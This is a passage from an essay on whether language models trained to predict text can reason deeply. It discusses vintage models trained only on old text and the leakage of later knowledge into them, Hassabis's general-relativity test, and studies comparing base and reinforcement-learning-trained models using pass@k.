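If one token in a hundred depends on reasoning and a model's overall excess loss is 0.1 bits per token, its excess loss on those tokens could average as much as 10 bits, so it might be unable to reason at all. If the overall excess loss is only 0.001 bits, the average on those tokens is at most 0.1 bits, so the model must predict them well. But if only one token in a million depends on reasoning, the overall excess loss would have to fall to a ten-millionth of a bit to give the same guarantee. Two models could therefore converge on everyday reasoning long before they converge on the rare kind that would show depth.

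There is some evidence of convergence. Roberts and colleagues found that the choice of text for measuring the loss changed the best number of parameters by more than 30% at smaller budgets, but by only a little over 10% at larger ones. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the best size for a model, not what the model can do. Jelassi and colleagues found equal reasoning scores at equal loss, which also suggests that some designs differ less in reasoning than in memory.

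The results of Nakamura and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their models got worse at word problems as the loss fell. However, they trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens, and they acknowledge that models with more experts might reason better too if trained on more text. Leading models train on far more text, so the decline may reflect a shortage of data more than what happens as the loss approaches its minimum.

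## Models trained only on text from before 1931

A test of deep reasoning needs problems that no one who wrote the model's training text had solved, which rules out school mathematics. The history of science has many problems that were once unsolved, such as finding the law behind Brahe's planetary records, but a modern model's training text contains the answers.

Hiding the names only partly helps. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters was given pairs of rival explanations from scientific disputes and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when arbitrary labels replaced them. On the dispute between Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, however, it was right every time even without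 the names, perhaps because it recognized the story. Replacing the names also lowered accuracy on two disputes that the researchers had made up. The model can't have remembered those, so the names themselves must have contained some clues.

Models trained only on text written before a certain date, which researchers call vintage language models, avoid this problem. If such a model produces a result that people discovered after that date, the result can't have been in its training text.

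### Hassabis's test

The best-known version of the idea comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that he described it at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis regards this as a test of whether an AI has general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for scientific breakthroughs in general.

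Nobody has yet trained a model that could take Hassabis's test with a reasonable chance of passing. The existing vintage models are small, and the largest was trained on text through 1930, when people had already written a great deal about general relativity.

### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the 1931 cutoff because American copyright had expired on everything published before that year.

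They also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, on modern web pages. The two models did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions about things nobody knew in 1930 roughly halved this difference. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain some of the rest. A model's knowledge thus depends heavily on the text it is trained on, while these basic skills seem to depend on it much less.

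To test how well talkie could anticipate the future, the researchers measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a daily *New York Times* feature. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This shows that the cutoff mostly worked, but it provides little evidence about forecasting, because a description of a moon landing contains names and terms that would surprise a reader from 1930, even one who had expected people to reach the moon.

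One test used Python, a programming language from 1991. The researchers showed talkie several short Python programs and asked it to write a new one. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct, which is generous because a model that succeeds on only 1% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one success. Even so, vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, though the vintage models improved slowly with size.

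All of talkie's correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. One prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. talkie copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. But it isn't deep reasoning, because a mathematician from 1930 who saw the same examples could surely have made the same change.

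In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Robin Sloan (2026) points out that a clever person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, and concludes that the model talkie can't, "not really". But that person would have a textbook and weeks of practice, while talkie can process only 2,048 tokens at once, or a few pages of text, according to its technical description, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*. The test measures what talkie can learn from those pages without further training.

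Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT. The GPT-3-level model does not seem to have appeared. In mid-September, the talkie announcement still listed it as planned for the summer. A later experiment on talkie's individual neurons, in Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?*, uses a 40-layer model, the same depth as the original talkie.

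### Asking a 19th-century model about 20th-century physics

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closer to Hassabis's test with GPT-1900, a model from a project named Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to the model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla then trained it on more physics text, next on sample answers to physics questions, and finally with reinforcement learning on observations that contradicted the physics of its time.

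Hla's model had to work out why 19th-century physics failed to explain phenomena such as radioactive decay, the light given off by hot objects, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Training rewarded the model for good reasoning. The version described on the model card scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, but the score is hard to interpret because the card does not define the scale. Hla also picked the point in training at which the score was highest, which makes a lucky result more likely. According to the model card, a later version did better.

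张, summarizing a report in *Nature*, says that the model occasionally gave a promising answer. Asked about the photoelectric effect, it suggested that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in small packets of energy. But the model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

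Even the promising answer may have come more from the training text than from reasoning. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and in the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses. A model trained on writing from that period could have borrowed either idea. Einstein went further by tying the energy of each packet of light to the light's frequency, which gave a formula that experimenters could check. A vaguer answer looks like a discovery mainly to readers who already know Einstein's result.

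Hla also gave the model a good deal of help by knowing which experiments would overturn the old physics and choosing them for the prompts. A physicist in 1899 had to decide which of many odd results mattered, much as Swanson had to notice that fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome were worth connecting. Hla even gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the elevator is accelerating upwards. Einstein had to think of that himself, and it became a foundation of general relativity.

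### Keeping later knowledge out

Tests of models trained on old text are reliable only if the text contains no later knowledge, but a surprising amount gets in. An early version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and the New Deal laws he had signed. The final version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some of this information probably came from modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or from misdated documents.

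Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind BrainBench, tried harder to prevent such leaks in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. The team removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes, but the model still produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both facts to journals that continued long after the cutoff but were included because the library's records dated every volume by the year the journal began.

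Several vintage models were tested for leaks with questions about 1,744 historical events. An answer counted as correct if it gave the right year and added something true that was not in the question. No model was correct on more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. This is weak evidence against leaks in TypewriterLM and GPT-1900, which were correct on only about 6.2% and 5.6% of the events before their cutoffs. A model that retains little of its training text will also retain little of what leaked into it. The chat version of talkie was correct on 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and larger models will presumably retain more still, including the leaks.

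A single leaked page could be enough to spoil the result of a test about relativity. A model doesn't need to recall the page word for word, since even a footnote saying that light bends near the sun would reveal the right direction.

Modern models are another source of leaks when they help with the further training a base model needs to answer questions well. There were no chatbot conversations in 1930, so Levine and colleagues took sample questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's replies and Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with it. After this training, an early version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern website. GPT-1900 learned partly from answers that modern models had written freely.

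Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only sample answers whose words came from a particular old passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". Testing the base model alone would avoid the problem but miss much of the model's knowledge. The base version of talkie recalled 2.9% of the earlier events, about a twelfth as many as the chat version.

### Why failure means little at this size

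GPT-1900 did not discover quantum mechanics, and it also could not reliably answer grade-school science questions. Luo and colleagues tested the base models on two sets of these questions, one easy and one harder. The questions were multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easy questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
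| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The modern wording of such tests puts vintage models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. But wording explains only part of the gap, since Qwen3-4B still did better than any of the vintage models, and even Qwen3-4B is too small to be expected to produce a new theory of gravity.

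The amount of training is part of the reason. Training talkie took about 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or 2 × 10²², operations by the formula in the previous section. GPT-3, trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, took roughly fifteen times as many, and today's leading models take far more than GPT-3. GPT-1900 took about a fiftieth as many as talkie if it was trained on its text only once.

Software that turns old pages into text often garbles them, which wastes some of the computation used in training. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the software's raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which is worse when the training text is supposed to predate 1931.

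Science is also a small part of the old text. The Royal Society's papers made up only 70 million of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, or 0.13%. The Harvard books include some science, but most of the text would reward a model for learning about other things. The reward for reasoning about physics is therefore small, as with the positions of Mars.

A failure is strong evidence against a theory only if the theory made success likely. Suppose one person believes that predicting text eventually produces deep reasoning, and another believes that it never does. The first person might still give a model of talkie's size only a one in a thousand chance of discovering relativity. If we thought the two views were equally likely to be right, the model's failure should lower our confidence in the first from 50% to about 49.97%.

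Easier discoveries would make better tests for models of this size. Levine and colleagues suggest several from just after talkie's cutoff, including Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for photocopying. If models of increasing size were tested on a range of such problems, from minor patents to major theories, we would learn more from the trend than from any single failure. If performance stopped improving well below the level of ordinary inventors, that would be real evidence against the view that predicting human text rewards deep reasoning.

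### Whether Einstein had enough data

Some researchers think that a language model of any size would fail Hassabis's test. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues this from the history of general relativity. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many observations, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks that language models are good at deduction and induction but can't do abduction.

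Zahavy argues that induction could not have led Einstein to general relativity because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly. Experiments had shown that gravity accelerates all objects equally, to within about one part in a billion. The only known discrepancy was in Mercury's orbit, which rotated slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers had tried to explain this with an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Much of the evidence for Einstein's theory, such as the bending of starlight during an eclipse, came after he published it.

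Newton's theory leaves about 43 arcseconds per century of the turning of Mercury's orbit unexplained. An astronomer could keep the theory, add this correction and predict Mercury's position about as well as Einstein could. Writing down a two-digit correction takes about 7 bits (log₂ 100). Relativity makes the correction unnecessary, but its equations are harder to state than Newton's, so even someone searching for the shortest description of the data would have had little reason to prefer it.

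One reply is that Einstein's theory is simpler in another sense, because it explains gravity and inertia together. Zahavy answers that this simplicity was visible only once the theory was finished. Einstein first spent years on complicated equations that turned out to be wrong, and a system looking for simplicity would have given up earlier or settled for the undiscovered planet as the explanation.

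A stronger reply is that a model could find relativity without being rewarded for that in particular, as Einstein did. Old text contains many accounts of people inventing explanations, and a model that predicts these accounts may learn something general about how to invent them, then apply it to a new problem. In the experiments on joining facts, skills did transfer in this way, but only to a limited extent. Zahavy's argument shows that the data on gravity would not have pushed a model towards relativity, but it leaves open whether training on everything else could have prepared one to find it.

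Zahavy also concedes that an AI could plausibly notice that Newton's idea of absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in the theory of electromagnetism. Given Einstein's assumptions, it could plausibly derive the rest, and AI systems have proved much harder results in mathematics. It might even have saved Einstein time. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistake, which delayed Einstein by two years.

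### What a success would show

This concession creates a problem for Hassabis's choice of date. Einstein had the idea behind the elevator thought experiment in 1907 and published it in a review of relativity he was writing at the time. A model trained on everything published up to 1911 would have that review in its training text, at least if the text included German. By Zahavy's account, Einstein would already have taken the most creative step, and much of the remaining work would be the kind that AI does well.

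Einstein would be one of the model's authors, as Kepler was in the example of Brahe's journal. By the test of handing over the facts, a model that found general relativity would therefore not have gone deeper than all of its authors, since one of them found it within four years. The result would still be extraordinary, because it would refute the view that a text predictor can only rearrange existing ideas and show that such a model can reason about as deeply as the best person it learned from. An earlier cutoff would make the test harder. Einstein published his first paper in 1901, so a model with GPT-1900's cutoff could not have learned from him.

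To be convincing, the result would have to be more than a suggestive phrase. General relativity gives the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession without any adjustment, so anyone could check the model's equations against a number that astronomers already knew in 1900. The prompts would also have to leave out the hints that Hla gave, and experimenters couldn't use a modern model to choose the best of a thousand attempts, because its training data would include the right answer.

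The most direct evidence about prediction would come from a base model that wrote out the theory after training only on old text. GPT-1900 also went through reinforcement learning, so even its good guess about light may not reflect what it learned from the text.

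## What reinforcement learning adds to a text predictor

Like GPT-1900, today's strongest models, including the systems that have proved new mathematical theorems, first learned to predict text and were then trained with reinforcement learning. It is therefore unclear which stage gave them their reasoning ability. If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing ability more often, then predicting human text can produce deep reasoning. But these models are poor evidence of what prediction can produce if reinforcement learning creates the ability.

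### Two views of what human text can teach

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that prediction is not enough. They accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but write that it "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important fields. In their view, developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the text that could improve a strong model. They add that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people understand, so existing text can't contain them.

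A model that learns to reason from people also learns their mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event in terms of spirits, and a model trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton therefore want AI systems to learn from the measured results of their own actions, such as the strength of a new material they designed. If an expert judges the design instead, the system can't learn from a good idea that the expert fails to recognize.

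Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But since AlphaProof started from human proofs, it doesn't show what a system can learn from experience alone.

The claim that text can't contain new insights is also too strong, since Brahe's journal contained evidence for laws that nobody had yet found. Learning from experience does have one clear advantage, because a system can choose the experiment that would distinguish two theories, while a text predictor has only the observations people happened to write down.

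The opposite view is that a base model can already solve the hard problems but rarely does, and that reinforcement learning only makes it succeed more often. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the version trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at the same problems.

### Counting successes over many attempts

In the reinforcement learning in dispute, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program scores each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer, without grading the steps in between.

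Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

The ranking of two models can therefore reverse as *k* grows. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on a test per attempt, while a trained version has a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the base model scores 1%. With 256 attempts, the trained model scores 50% and the base model scores 92%.

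A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. It measures which solutions a model can produce, and such a measure is meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts, since random typing would eventually produce any solution.

### Where base models overtook trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The six sets of problems ranged from grade-school arithmetic to the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students. On the hardest sets, each model had 1,024 attempts per problem.

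On a single attempt, the trained models did better, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics with pictures gave similar results, though the starting models in those tests had already received some further training.

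More training widened the gap. The table shows how a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters did on 821 competition problems that were not in its training set.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could easily have written them, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current reinforcement learning adds no new ways of reasoning.

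Some of the differences are too small to support such a general conclusion. When Yue and colleagues compared six versions of reinforcement learning, pass@256 on the competition problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and the best version scored slightly higher than the base model. On an easier set, all six scored slightly higher. *What Broke & Why* (2026) later reported that pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after training, but with only 30 problems, this is a difference of one problem.

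Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model did extend what a base model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This training is also next-token prediction, but on text from a better source, as with the chess models that learned from Stockfish. We can't infer from this result where the ability first came from, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

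### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts an answer as right however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models may therefore do well at large *k* partly by luck.

To correct for this, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. The study compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments.

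On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model now stayed ahead of the base model through 1,024 attempts. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training text was collected. Training made little difference on two easier sets because the base model could already solve most problems properly within a few attempts. It made no difference on Minerva, perhaps because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

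Wen and colleagues also showed why rewarding right answers can improve a model's reasoning even when the reasoning itself isn't graded. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Correct reasoning gets an average reward of 0.9, which is above the overall average, so training makes it more likely and makes faulty reasoning, which averages 0.1, less likely. The argument fails if a model often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many right answers to easy problems did still contain faulty reasoning even after long training.

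Luck can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, though. They read the base model's successful solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it could solve, and found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them. On the hardest AIME problems, after removing those that were easy to guess, they found sound reasoning at least once for five of the six clear cases. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. The base models could evidently reason correctly on many problems, but they may have done so less often than pass@k suggests.

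### Why training often stops at the base model's limit

Reinforcement learning can't learn from a problem that the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain this with the formula that the usual method applies to each group of attempts:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* was right and 0 if it was wrong, *r̄* is the group's average and *σ* is its standard deviation. In practice, a tiny number added to *σ* prevents division by zero. *A*ᵢ sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every attempt gets zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

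If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, more than 99.9% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success. Training will therefore almost always skip the problem the model has most to learn from.

*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tests whether models notice when a familiar physics formula no longer applies. Reinforcement learning brought a small model to the level of DeepSeek V4 Flash with its reasoning turned off, but it rarely helped with kinds of problem that the base model had never solved in 64 attempts. On seven of eight hard kinds, the model earned no reward in about 8,500 training attempts per kind. Training longer or changing the reward did not remove this limit.

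Reinforcement learning tends to help with problems that the model could already solve some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were right. Much of the overall improvement came from better answer formatting, though longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

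### Getting similar ability by sampling

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely solutions more likely, we should be able to get the same effect without training. In the chess experiments, a low temperature did this for single moves. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) did it for whole solutions by raising each one's probability to the fourth power, which favors solutions that are likely as a whole.

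An invented example shows the difference, using the second power to keep the numbers simple. Suppose first step A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, while first step B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. A low temperature applied token by token squares the total probability of each step, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so the model usually takes B. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so A becomes more likely. This method therefore makes the model less likely to take first steps that look promising but lead to no particularly good solution.

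No program can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du's method repeatedly picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and tends to keep the new version if the base model gives it a higher probability. On 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a Qwen model specialized in mathematics from 49.6% to 74.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.5%. On a programming test, the method scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the version trained with reinforcement learning, which had trained only on mathematics. The method did not reduce the variety of solutions, but it generated about nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

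However, sampling at an ordinary low temperature had already reached 69.0% on the 500 problems, so whole-solution sampling added less than 6 points. On harder problems it may add nothing. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used Karan and Du's method on the AIME with two newer Qwen base models and found no consistent improvement over always choosing the most likely token. Reinforcement learning did clearly better on the same problems.

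To see what the training had changed, Zhang and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens, yet single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, nearly as high as the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, gave about a third of the improvement. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, made the results worse.

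The base model could thus carry out most of a solution but often chose badly at a few important points. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination of the two solved 67.5%. The combination's lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the trained model probably is not. This suggests that the trained model had learned useful choices that its own pass@k did not fully reflect, because it had also lost some variety.

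### Solving what the base model never solved

In several experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning have gone beyond what the base model could do. An often-cited example is ProRL, a 2025 experiment with unusually long training. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues note that the experiment found new patterns of reasoning but also a loss in pass@k.

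The clearest evidence since then comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), which describes an artificial task with 80 test problems at five levels of difficulty. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model failed even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After 32,768 attempts without a success, its average chance of success was very probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. But these problems require shortcuts, and a shortcut would count as new reasoning only if it combined steps in a valid way. An invalid shortcut can also happen to give the right answer.

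The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model partway through its original training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems. When the same model was first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

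Another way past the limit is to change what earns a reward. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the usual goal, a high average success rate, with one based on the logarithm of the success rate. Going from 1% to 2% on a problem then counts as much as going from 50% to 100%, so hard problems matter more. The resulting model solved every problem that the base model and an ordinarily trained one could solve, plus three more. The base model gave low probability to the new model's solutions, unlike the solutions that Yue and colleagues examined.

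Partial credit can help too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced a target output about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when it rewarded only complete success, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. This resembles the path task, where the model could learn the lookups once each one lowered the loss by itself. The improvement isn't quite evidence of a new ability, though, because with a 0.5% chance per attempt, the original model would already succeed at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time.

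Cai and colleagues used a stronger model as a teacher to get past the problem of all-wrong groups. In each of three rounds, they gave the model being trained up to 256 attempts per problem to find problems barely within or just beyond its reach. They trained it on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. But the model's new ways of solving problems may have come from the teacher, as they did when Yue's team used DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

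Evidence from longer tasks is promising but limited. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to search for information did better with its best of two attempts than its base model did with its best of 16. But 16 attempts may be too few for this comparison, because base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed hundreds to catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning.

### When small improvements add up

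Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at steps it already knows, it can make the model much better at long problems. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the proof with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is still below 1%. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

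The base model could already produce every step, so in a sense it already had the proof, but nobody would have found the whole proof by sampling. For long problems, it therefore matters less whether training adds new kinds of reasoning or only makes the old kinds more reliable. People would also struggle to write a long proof if they made a mistake on every tenth line.

None of these experiments shows depth, because people had already solved the problems. But reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to know the solution. For a formal proof, it needs only a program that can check each step, and the reward is the same whether or not anyone has proved the theorem before. Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest here, because prediction rewards a model for a new proof only if the proof helps it predict something that people wrote.

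### Rewarding thoughts that help predict text

Reinforcement learning can also use ordinary text, with no list of problems and answers. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, had a model write a short thought before predicting the next token, and rewarded the thought according to how much it improved the prediction. In bits, the reward is

$$r = \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid \text{text so far, thought})}{\bar{p}(x \mid \text{text so far})}$$

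where *x* is the token that actually came next. The bottom of the fraction is the probability given by a slightly older version of the model, averaged over recent training, without the thought. If that version gives the token a probability of 1/8 and the model with the thought gives it 1/2, the thought earns log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A thought that makes the prediction worse earns a negative reward. The model writes several thoughts at the same point in the text, and training makes the better ones more likely.

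On average, the reward equals the reduction in loss compared with the version that doesn't think. The goal is the same as in ordinary prediction, but the model can think before it predicts. This partly makes up for having only one forward pass per token.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a Qwen base model with 1.7 billion parameters this way on a billion tokens of general text. For comparison, they trained the same base model by ordinary prediction on the same tokens. The table shows average percentage scores on mathematics and science tests.

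| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.4 | 34.5 |
| More ordinary prediction | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| RLP | 31.7 | 39.7 |

Writing thoughts takes extra computation, but RLP reportedly kept its advantage when the comparison model used the same amount of computation on 35 times as much text. Ordinary prediction therefore had not taught the model something useful. But RLP was only about one point ahead in mathematics, where we might expect reasoning to matter most.

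Another experiment used a model with 12 billion parameters. Its average over all the tests rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, but its score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. On the academic knowledge test MMLU, its score rose from 54% to 79%. The model can hardly have learned that many new facts in such a short period of training, so it probably got better at using the ones it knew. Much of the overall gain could also come from other training, since the gap between the original and the trained model shrank from 18.5 points to about 3 after both had the same further training on worked solutions and mathematics problems.

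Experts can answer the questions in these tests, so the gains are not evidence of depth. They do show that a model can be rewarded on ordinary text for working something out in writing before it predicts, which makes the argument from Brahe's journal more realistic. A model trained with RLP could calculate where Mars should be and earn a reward if the calculation improved its prediction. But it would seldom get the chance, because Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded thoughts at one randomly chosen token per document. In the earlier example, a trillion tokens of text contained 10,000 positions of Mars, so a random choice would land on one of them about once in 100 million tries.

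## Open mathematical problems: old solutions found, new proofs written

Open mathematical problems test depth better than school mathematics or chess do, because nobody is known to have solved them and a computer can check a proposed proof line by line. Until 2026, models' record on these problems suggested that they had discovered very little, despite having read a great deal.

### The case that models are only well-read

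In a 2025 article in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued for thinking of large models as cultural technologies rather than intelligent agents. Like writing, printing and libraries, the models let people use what others have learned. On this view, asking a chatbot a question is more like using a very good library than consulting an expert, and a library doesn't prove theorems, even though it contains more than any of its authors knew.

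Since 2023, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, has asked AI researchers why models that had memorized almost everything people had written had not combined any of it into a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice when two conditions shared a symptom and find new cures that way. Swanson had made this kind of connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome after reading far less.

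### Ten Erdős problems

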